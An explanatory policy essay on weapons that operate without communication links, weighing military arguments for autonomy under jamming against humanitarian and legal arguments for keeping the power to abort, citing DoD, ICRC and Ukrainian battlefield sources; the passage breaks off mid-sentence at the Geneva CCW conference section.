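# Weapons that operate without communication links: the loss of recall, abort and predictability

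## What a weapon loses when its link is cut

Many modern weapons, including drones, missiles and guided bombs, have a link to the people who launch them. The link can run over radio, satellite, wire or optical fibre, and it carries commands to the weapon and pictures or data back. Armed forces attack each other's links, mostly by jamming, which covers a radio signal with noise. One response is to build weapons that can finish an attack without a link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, says lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used in military operations where communications are degraded or denied. Without a link, nobody can recall such a weapon (order it to turn back or stand down), abort its attack before it strikes, or see what it is doing.

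A US Navy test shows how a strike can go when the link works. *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities* (Tomkins, 2015) reports that the destroyer USS Gridley launched a Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile carrying a camera. The missile took a picture of battle damage, sent it to fleet headquarters over a two-way satellite link, and circled to await instructions. Controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a Navy range off the coast of California. According to NAVAIR, the Navy's air systems command, controllers can switch this model to any of 15 targets stored before launch or send it new GPS coordinates.

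If an enemy had jammed the satellite link from the start, the missile would still have an engine, a navigation system and a target. It would take its picture but could not send it. Depending on how the planners had programmed it, it would either circle until its fuel ran low or fly to the aim point in its memory. The controllers in Bahrain might have learned by then that a fishing boat had drifted onto the range, but they could not send the missile new instructions. Afterwards they would need an aircraft or a satellite to find out whether the missile had hit anything.

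### What the link carries

The link does several jobs, and some are much easier to replace than others.

The largest loss is the operators' ability to choose the target. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link as a "tether" through which operators fly the drone, navigate, identify targets and fire. In Ukraine, a strike by a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. If the link fails before they have picked a target, the drone either attacks nothing or its software picks one.

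If the link fails later, the target has already been chosen, but the weapon still has to hit it. The American Small Diameter Bomb II, a 250-pound glide bomb for use against moving targets, can receive updates as it glides from the aircraft that dropped it or from a third party. Terminal guidance, meaning onboard steering during the last stretch of flight, can partly replace such updates, but it also makes mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator with a working link and a second or two to react might have steered it back to the vehicle.

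Information about friendly forces and civilians is harder to replace, because the weapon's own sensors cannot detect much of it. A camera cannot show that a friendly patrol entered a wood ten minutes ago or that a ceasefire has begun. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian drone operators use an application called Mission Control to avoid friendly fire. What they read there can affect a drone in flight only if they can still steer it. Planners can load some of this information in advance. The Small Diameter Bomb II, for example, can observe an exclusion zone, an area it must not strike. A zone loaded before release works without a link, but it does not reflect anything that changed after it was drawn.

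A weapon whose link is cut also can't receive an order to stop its attack. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the SDB II's data link provides target updates in flight, retargeting, tracking and, if required, an abort. The Air Force had released 59 of the bombs from F-15E aircraft by December 2019, and DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* records that the trials included a commanded abort as well as operation under GPS jamming. These results do not show that an abort works under jamming in general, because GPS jamming interferes with navigation and can leave the data link that carries the abort order unaffected.

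Finally, the link lets commanders see the result of an attack. Without it, they may send a second weapon at a wreck or cross off a target that survived. They also miss errors, such as a weapon swerving, and so can't learn from them. Analysts know about the Lancet and the debris because footage of the attack exists.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Operators can do this for a weapon in flight only through its communication link. If the link fails, the only control that remains is what people exercised beforehand.

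### Jamming and spoofing

A link can fail without enemy action. Hills block radio signals, distance weakens them, and the curve of the Earth can block the path between a ground antenna and a low-flying drone. An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the receiver's frequency. If the noise is strong enough compared with the operator's signal, the receiver cannot recover the message.

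In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer is ten times closer to the drone than the operator is and transmits at the same power, its signal arrives a hundred times stronger. Links often fail in the last part of the flight because a drone on its way to a defended target flies away from its operator and towards the defender's jammers. They can also fail early. In 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that the Russians had placed their jammers along the front line, so pilots struggled to hold a connection from launch. The two directions of a link can also fail separately, because the drone receives the commands and the operator receives the video. An operator may therefore go on watching a drone that no longer responds.

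Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. The usual example is a counterfeit satellite signal that makes a drone miscalculate its position and steer by the wrong one. When jamming cuts off a signal, the weapon's software can detect the loss and start a response that the designer chose in advance. Successful spoofing doesn't trigger that response because the software detects no loss. Good encryption makes it hard to forge a command, but it doesn't help a receiver pick out a faint signal from noise. The Small Diameter Bomb II has an encrypted data link, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*.

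The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. directive governing such weapons, lists jamming and spoofing separately among the causes of weapon failure. A weapon built to work without a link has no command channel to jam, but if it navigates by satellite, spoofed signals can still give it a false position and send it to the wrong place.

### What happens after the link fails

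Most drones and ground robots that lose their link become, in the words of CSIS, "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course." Designers have a few better options.

A drone that loses its link can fly home, as many civilian drones do. This suits a reusable aircraft, but it depends on navigation that the same jamming may have disrupted. The drone can also circle and wait for the link to return, though fuel limits the wait and the designer still has to choose what happens next. Or it can self-destruct, which ends the danger of a stray armed weapon but destroys the drone and whatever lies beneath it. For the attacker, the drawback of all three options is that the jamming succeeds and the target survives.

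A weapon can instead continue to a target an operator has already chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives onto its target and explodes). These versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their flight paths after the radio signal dropped.

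The remaining option is to search for a new target. The Israeli Harpy drone did a narrow version of this from the early 1990s, finding radars by their emissions and attacking them. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as an autonomous loitering munition, reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. The extent of its autonomy is uncertain. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy throughout a mission, and that Russia is the closest.

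Outsiders have trouble telling whether a weapon that lost its link continued to a target a person had chosen or searched for one itself. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputed. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether a person had chosen those targets before the connection ended. The missing connection does not show this, and both kinds of attack look the same from the ground.

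### Degrees of autonomy

The Department of Defense also distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still perform other functions by itself, including tracking and identifying possible targets, timing the shot and homing in.

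The classification therefore depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A type of target does not count. A drone sent after six particular tanks is a semi-autonomous weapon, while an identical drone sent after any tank of that model is an autonomous one.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Operators sitting beside the weapon, as with a ship's defensive gun, can supervise it through a cable, but if they supervise by radio, jamming prevents them from intervening. The weapon still counts as operator-supervised because the definition concerns its design, yet it operates like any other autonomous weapon unless its makers have programmed it to stop when the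 link is lost.

The effect of cutting a weapon's link depends as much on what the weapon is permitted to do alone as on what it is able to do. The Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. However, an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. If that approval has to travel over the link, the drone cannot attack once the link is cut. Removing the approval step would make the drone resistant to jamming, but would also make it an autonomous weapon.

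"Fire-and-forget" weapons are homing munitions that need no guidance from the operator after launch. Some switch on their seeker, the sensor that finds the target, only when they are well on their way. They fit awkwardly into the semi-autonomous category. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that they count as semi-autonomous because a person has identified the target. But the seeker homes on any suitable object in its field of view, which the directive calls the acquisition basket, whether or not that object is the one the person chose. Users therefore rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the intended target is in the basket when the seeker switches on. If another suitable object is there, the weapon may hit that instead.

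Just Security gives a case where it might not. A brigade sends drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The definitions may change, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

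### Time out of contact

The problem with the scattered tanks arises from elapsed time. Time out of contact is the period from the last moment an operator can change what a weapon does until the weapon strikes, expires or is recovered. For a weapon that flies straight to its target, it equals the distance remaining at that last moment divided by the weapon's speed.

How long a weapon flies out of contact depends on its speed as well as its distance from the target. A small drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres per second is out of contact for 20 seconds. A long-range drone that loses its link 100 kilometres out and flies at 40 metres per second is out of contact for 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. A missile covering the same 100 kilometres at 250 metres per second would take under seven minutes. These speeds are illustrative and not those of any particular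 model. Mines, which the US directive excludes entirely, are the extreme case because they may wait for months.

During a 20-second flight, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres, and a truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300. During a 2,500-second flight, the walker covers nearly four kilometres and the truck more than 37. The area in which either might be grows with the square of the time, so it is more than 15,000 times larger after the long flight than after the short one. A school bus that was nowhere near the target at the last contact can be parked beside it at impact.

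Even with a working link, the last second or two of almost any attack cannot be corrected, because an operator needs a moment to see a problem and react, and a diving weapon needs room to turn. People disagree about how much more time without control to accept, and for what purpose. One view is that armed forces need weapons that can act without a link, because otherwise an enemy with good jammers can disarm them. Another is that people should be able to call a weapon off until it strikes, and should give up the attack if they cannot protect the link. A third view accepts time out of contact if people set the permitted targets, area and duration before launch, and the weapon stops when it reaches those limits.

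## The case for weapons that act without a link

Most people who argue for weapons that work without a link reason from the war in Ukraine. Michael Carey, who heads an American AI governance group, makes the general case in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. He says a person can approve each strike only if there is a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. He thinks the war has undermined all three and calls the approval requirement "effectively dead". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, says in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade", a precise weapon that any soldier with basic skills can use under heavy jamming.

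Supporters make six main arguments. Some justify only a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has picked, while others, if they hold, would also justify a drone that searches for targets by itself.

### Jamming

The simplest argument is that a weapon that needs a link is useless where the enemy jams the link. Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi's unit moved to Huliaipole, in southern Ukraine, in January 2023, and within two weeks it had lost three small Mavic camera drones to jamming and other causes. Later, near Bakhmut, it often lost drones on their first flight, according to the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, finds that jamming can effectively close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled first-person-view (FPV) drones. In response, more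 Ukrainian drones can now complete a mission after Russian jamming cuts them off, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th "Raid" Regiment, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of drones that jamming stops. Most of the numbers come from the units doing the jamming:

- Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps said it suppressed up to 95% of enemy drones, in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025). It made the claim in a message for a military holiday honouring electronic-warfare specialists, and gave no sector or period.
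- A Russian counter-drone unit said that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. Distance and terrain caused some of those failures.
- The 413th Regiment reported jamming 696 Russian drones in 19 days in the summer of 2026, of which 646 were FPVs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. Without the number that got through, this gives no rate.

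A fourth figure concerns a different kind of drone, the long-range Shahed type. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* covers two months of attacks by these drones, probably in late 2024. Most Shaheds of that period flew to coordinates loaded before launch, so they had no operator's link to jam. Ukraine brought them down by interfering with their satellite navigation.

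Many links also survive. Front-line jammers that transmit in all directions typically protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), and the officers and manufacturers it interviewed agreed that drones held the initiative. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, gives part of the reason. In 2023 most FPVs used two radio bands, but they have since spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front do not cover the whole range. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* likewise finds that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although the video links remain vulnerable. Some forces have replaced the radio link with a cable. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National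 Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The argument from jamming is therefore strongest where jamming covers every frequency a drone might use and a cable is impractical. It would fail if armed forces could keep enough links open at a tolerable cost, or if the same jamming stopped the autonomous drones.

### The comparison with shells

Nobody can recall an artillery shell, an unguided bomb or most missiles. Weapons that act alone aren't new either. The Conversation's *How Russian and Iranian drone strikes further dehumanize warfare* traces self-propelled torpedoes and naval mines to the mid-1800s. Supporters of autonomy say critics compare an autonomous drone with a perfectly supervised one, which jamming has already ruled out. If the drone can't fly, the commander will probably shell the position instead.

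According to Watling, assault units in Ukraine jam heavily before they attack. This also disrupts their own drones, and they then rely more on unguided artillery. A shell arrives soon after firing, works in bad weather and needs no communication link.

But a shell lands at or near the point where its crew aimed it. Misses scatter around that point in a pattern that gunners know and that doesn't depend on what is there, so the commander can work out before firing who is in danger. With a searching drone, people choose an area and a type of target, and the software chooses the aim point. Nearly all of a gun's shells might land within 200 metres of the aim point, a circle of about 0.13 square kilometres. A drone searching a square two kilometres on each side could strike anywhere in four square kilometres, an area about 32 times as large.

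The drone's mistakes also differ from a shell's. If its software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, the drone will steer towards a tractor anywhere in the square, while a shell would hit that tractor only by chance. The drone may search for half an hour, whereas a shell is usually in the air for about a minute.

The drone has some advantages over artillery. Watling reports that Ukrainian forces generally consider eight to ten artillery rounds enough to destroy a soft target, and each round endangers anyone near the aim point. A small drone carries one small charge, and it may not attack at all if its software finds no match.

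The comparison with shells fits a drone that loses its link after its operator has locked it onto a target, but it fits poorly for a drone that searches for targets itself. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, said of the drones in a reported autonomous attack near Bakhmut: "Everything it sees will be killed." He describes the drone by what it sees, whereas a gunner would describe a shell by where it will land. Homing missiles and torpedoes are closer to the searching drone because their seekers can also pick the wrong object. But crews usually fire them at something they have already detected, often at sea or in the air, where there are fewer bystanders.

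Carey compares autonomous drones with minefields and "kill boxes", areas that commanders open to fire for a set time. This is better than the comparison with shells, but it implies that a searching drone needs boundaries that a shell does not. To defend the comparison with shells, supporters would need records showing that searching drones hit the wrong people no more often than artillery does on similar ground. The comparison would be wrong if drones repeatedly struck places that no commander would have shelled.

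### The operator's survival

Drone operators reveal their position when they transmit. One of the main tasks of Rubicon, a Russian unit that Forces News puts at about 5,000 people, is to intercept these signals and track down their source. An analyst told RFE/RL that one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told CNN that his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas within a week of Rubicon's arrival near Kostiantynivka. These are particular units' worst weeks, not average losses, but they explain why Ukrainian commanders care so much about the problem. In Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), one operator says that pilots are harder to replace than drones.

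Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". Yet The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes his near-term aim as letting operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, which would require more communication links. Full autonomy is a later goal. An operator hundreds of kilometres from the front is safe from Russia's Rubicon drone unit, even if the unit can still hit an antenna near the front.

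Giving off no control signal does not fully protect a crew either. Watling notes that the Russians also find and strike pilots who steer by fibre-optic cable, which emits no such signal. Someone still has to carry an autonomous drone forward and launch it. The main benefit of autonomy is that the crew can then leave straight away, whereas an FPV pilot has to stay in one place until the drone strikes. Casualty records could show how much this matters. If crews who launch and leave die about as often as crews who stay to steer, or if remote piloting saves as many lives, crew safety gives little reason to remove the link.

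### More weapons than pilots

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Its front-line units operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief. Watling observed that drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit. "Walrus", a developer for the National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomous weapons could let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. New operators would also need less training. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, that training on drones with autonomous features takes between half an hour and a day.

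The case is strongest in air defence. When dozens of drones attack at once, there may not be time for a person to approve each interception, and The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. A drone carrying explosives is also harder to mistake for a civilian than a truck is.

Against ground targets, the shortage of pilots is a weaker reason to remove people from the decision. Steering a drone takes a person's full attention for the whole flight. Approving a target takes much less, so one person might approve attacks by ten drones that steer themselves. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, and warns that tired staff may approve whatever the software suggests. But if 100 analysts shared the work, each would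 check about 17 a day. The time available for each check depends on the number of analysts as well as the speed of the software.

More launches would help little if the drones could not find their targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots had spotted. The Fourth Law itself expects AI to reduce operators' workload over the next two or three years but not to replace them. The manpower argument would fail if a shortage of good target information, rather than of pilots, limited the number of successful strikes.

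### Harm to bystanders

Some supporters argue on humanitarian grounds that an accurate weapon without a link may harm fewer bystanders than an inaccurate one whose link keeps failing. An armed drone brought down by jamming falls somewhere its operator did not choose. CSIS found that with autonomous navigation, Ukrainian forces could often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. On those numbers, autonomous drones would cause more harm per target destroyed only if each was more than four times as dangerous to bystanders as a piloted one.

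This calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, which concern navigation, not a drone's ability to tell a soldier from a farmer. CSIS also says that the strikes are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". A weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots avoid automatic lock-on whenever they still have video, because lock-on makes their attacks much less effective against most targets.

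A working link doesn't protect civilians from an operator who means to hit them. The Institute for the Study of War compiled Ukrainian official reports of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. Some supporters of weapons without links conclude that the attacker's intentions matter more than the link. That is true of deliberate attacks, but it does not show that a weapon without a link would make fewer mistakes.

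At least one deadly strike counts against these weapons. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the wreckage showed that an onboard AI system had selected the target. One strike does not show which kind of weapon is more dangerous, and a Russian pilot might have attacked the same station.

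To settle the humanitarian argument, investigators would need to count the bystanders harmed per target destroyed by each kind of weapon in similar places. This will be difficult because a weapon with little or no data link may leave behind no video or operator logs (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Supporters who rely on the argument therefore have good reason to want onboard recorders and inspections after each strike, although a recorder may not survive the explosion.

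### Competition between armed forces

The last argument is that a side that accepts the risks of autonomy gains an advantage over one that doesn't. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has predicted that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027, Euromaidan Press reports. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, described a Russian Molniya drone that had struck a Ukrainian site with a camera and a computer on board but no control antenna. "This is where everything is heading," he said (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*). Maksym Savanevskyi told LB.ua that development of the technology can no longer be stopped, though his company, The Fourth Law, sells it. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, says that a country "facing an existential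 threat" will use "whatever means possible".

Armed forces deciding whether to adopt weapons that act without a link face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by adopting them whatever the other does, yet both may end up worse off than if neither had. If only Russia has drones that work despite jamming, Ukraine suffers. If both have them, much of the advantage cancels out, and both are left with weapons that nobody can call off. This explains why armed forces may adopt such weapons, but it does not show that the result is good.

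It also depends on the earlier arguments, because an enemy gains no advantage from autonomous drones that hit too few targets or too many of the wrong things. Even if the drones work, the best reply may be a better defence, such as interceptors or physical barriers, rather than a matching weapon.

Ukraine offers mixed evidence for the argument from competition. The country faces the kind of threat Hoskins describes, yet its defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media. Some Ukrainian military experts fear that international rules would put their country at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignores them. The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that it strongly disagrees, because higher standards of testing and oversight make its products more reliable and help it work with foreign partners. The argument would be much weaker if armed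 forces that kept such rules fought as well as those that dropped them, or if rivals could verify a shared limit. Verification would be hard because the same drone can carry either software that only follows a chosen target or software that searches for one.

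## The case for keeping the power to call a weapon off

Opponents of weapons that act alone argue that if jamming cuts the link before a person has picked a target, the weapon should give up the attack, even though the target then survives. They reason that circumstances change between launch and impact. A truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families by noon. An operator with a working link can learn this and turn the weapon away, but a weapon searching alone will attack any truck that matches its target profile, the general description of a target in its software.

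The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives the fullest version of this view. Its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines autonomous weapons much as the US directive does, which excludes weapons that only lock onto a target a person has chosen. The ICRC's objections therefore don't apply to a drone that loses its link after its operator has locked it onto a tank.

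### Humanitarian and military supporters

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. ICRC official Laurent Gisel stressed in August 2026 that the organisation does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty, as do many governments.

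Some military writers want to keep control for other reasons. In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* (2026), Jack Schwencke supports keeping a human "on the loop" to supervise the weapon and step in if needed, and calls this preference "more than a normative one".

Commanders have practical reasons to agree with him. They give orders expecting to be able to change them. If headquarters moves the attack or a government agrees to a truce, a weapon out of contact keeps following its old orders. It might hit a neutral country's ship, or a nuclear power's radar, after political leaders had decided to hold back. The country attacked could not quickly tell this from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, concludes that human commanders must keep the capacity to "monitor,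 intervene, redirect or terminate action". It argues that present AI systems cannot accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes the case from his own mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts that his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in August 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that close ground combat depends on judging what people intend, such as whether a figure in a window is hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot, and that software cannot do this.

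This story can also support the other side, because a trained person with radios and air support made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him, but he objects to software making the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, so his argument gives little reason to insist on a communication link there.

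### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The legal argument rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards this duty as customary law, which binds all states.

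The ICRC's reasoning from this duty to autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. The law places its duties on people. Software can carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. An attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The duty to cancel therefore lasts for the whole flight. Lawyers disagree about this step. If the attack began only when the weapon picked a target, the duty might last a few seconds instead of 40 minutes.
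3. Instructions issued before the attack are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues after launch.
4. Users must therefore be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, it needs an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup.

The ICRC prefers a weapon that people can stop, but it does not rule out one that stops itself. Its position is therefore less strict than a rule that a weapon nobody can stop should not choose targets.

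The duty to cancel an attack arises only if the need to do so "becomes apparent". Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and attack army trucks, and during its flight the soldiers get out of one truck and civilians get in. If the drone has no link and nobody else is watching, the change never becomes apparent to anyone on the attacking side. On a literal reading, the duty to cancel then never arises, so an attacker could escape it by choosing a weapon that sends nothing back.

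Now suppose a second drone films the civilians boarding. The commander knows that the attack has become unlawful but cannot reach the weapon. Under the treaty, such an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel it, and feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The commander cannot cancel this attack because there is no link to the weapon.

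Supporters of autonomy reply that the law cannot demand the impossible. Nobody can cancel a shell in the air, yet armies may lawfully fire shells. On this view, the law requires care when care is possible. For a weapon without a link, that means before launch, when the commander can check the area, choose a narrow type of target and limit the flight time.

The ICRC answers that the commander also chose the weapon. Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, and the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not in itself excuse the lack of a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have carried out the strike and let someone abort it, the commander may have been required to use that drone instead.

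Where jamming has disabled every weapon with a radio link and cable-guided weapons cannot reach the target, the commander must choose between an autonomous weapon, artillery and no attack. The law may still rule out the autonomous weapon, because its user must ensure before launch that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. In that case, the weapon would be ruled out because the commander could not foresee its strikes well enough, not because it lacked a link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a treaty. If Article 57 of Additional Protocol I plainly required a working link, a new rule on human supervision would add little.

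### Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It argues that many such weapons are already unlawful. The law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning users cannot direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC compares using a weapon with unpredictable software to "blind firing".

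It focuses particularly on two kinds of software. One is opaque, so even the people who reviewed the weapon cannot explain why it chose a target. The other keeps learning after launch, so the weapon may behave differently in the air than it did in testing. A developer can prevent learning in flight by freezing the software before launch, but frozen software may still be opaque.

The ICRC's word "sufficiently" leaves open how low a weapon's error rate must be and how certainly it must be known. Gunners know a shell's scatter in advance, but the error rate of software that recognises vehicles can change with the season, the camouflage or the kinds of tractor that local farmers drive. A commander would need to know the error rate for the place where the weapon will search.

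A communication link lets an operator call off some of an unpredictable weapon's mistaken attacks, but it does not make the weapon predictable. The ICRC would ban such a weapon even with a link, because supervision can fail and the operator may have only seconds to intervene.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is based on how quickly a person's legal status can change. Soldiers become protected from attack as soon as they surrender or their wounds leave them defenceless. A soldier putting down a rifle may look the same to a sensor as one about to aim it. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of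 breaking the law.

Tanks, radars and warships differ from soldiers because they remain military targets from launch to impact. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It repeated that demand, and its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) because the experts' draft text contained neither. The case for being able to stop a weapon is therefore much stronger for a drone that targets infantry than for one that targets radars, although a radar can also have civilians beside it.

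### Responsibility for the deaths

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asked who had intended the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. The operators, he wrote, had "selected a target category, not a victim". Once jamming cuts a drone off, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, when they had not seen the particular thing it would hit. Because international criminal law requires intent, he concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably, with nobody watching, is unlikely to face prosecution.

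The usual reply is that whoever launches the weapon remains liable. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* compares an autonomous weapon with a human-operated interceptor battery. A commander can set either to "weapons free", which permits fire at anything not identified as friendly, and in both cases "owns the consequences". The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* likewise says that the commander keeps all responsibility for the mission.

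The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, because the ICRC also says that a person always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it. In 2019 the states in the UN weapons talks agreed that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", as Work (2021) notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. The two sides still disagree about whether a court could convict anyone.

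An army can dismiss a commander for carelessness, but a war crimes conviction usually takes more. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sends a searching drone over a crowded market would probably meet that test, but one who sends it over apparently empty fields, where it kills a lone farmer, probably would not. A gunner whose shell killed the same farmer probably would not meet it either, so this gap in the law existed before autonomous weapons.

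Cutting the link widens the accountability gap. An operator who watches a child walk up to the target and lets the strike go ahead has made a new decision, and the video may prove it. Without a link, there is no such decision to judge and often no recording. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Either could provide a remedy without proof of what a commander intended.

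### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A group of government experts adopted a draft text on 4 September 2026, and the members had to decide what to do with it at their review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, according to a UN transcript.

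Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. The main proposals and positions were:

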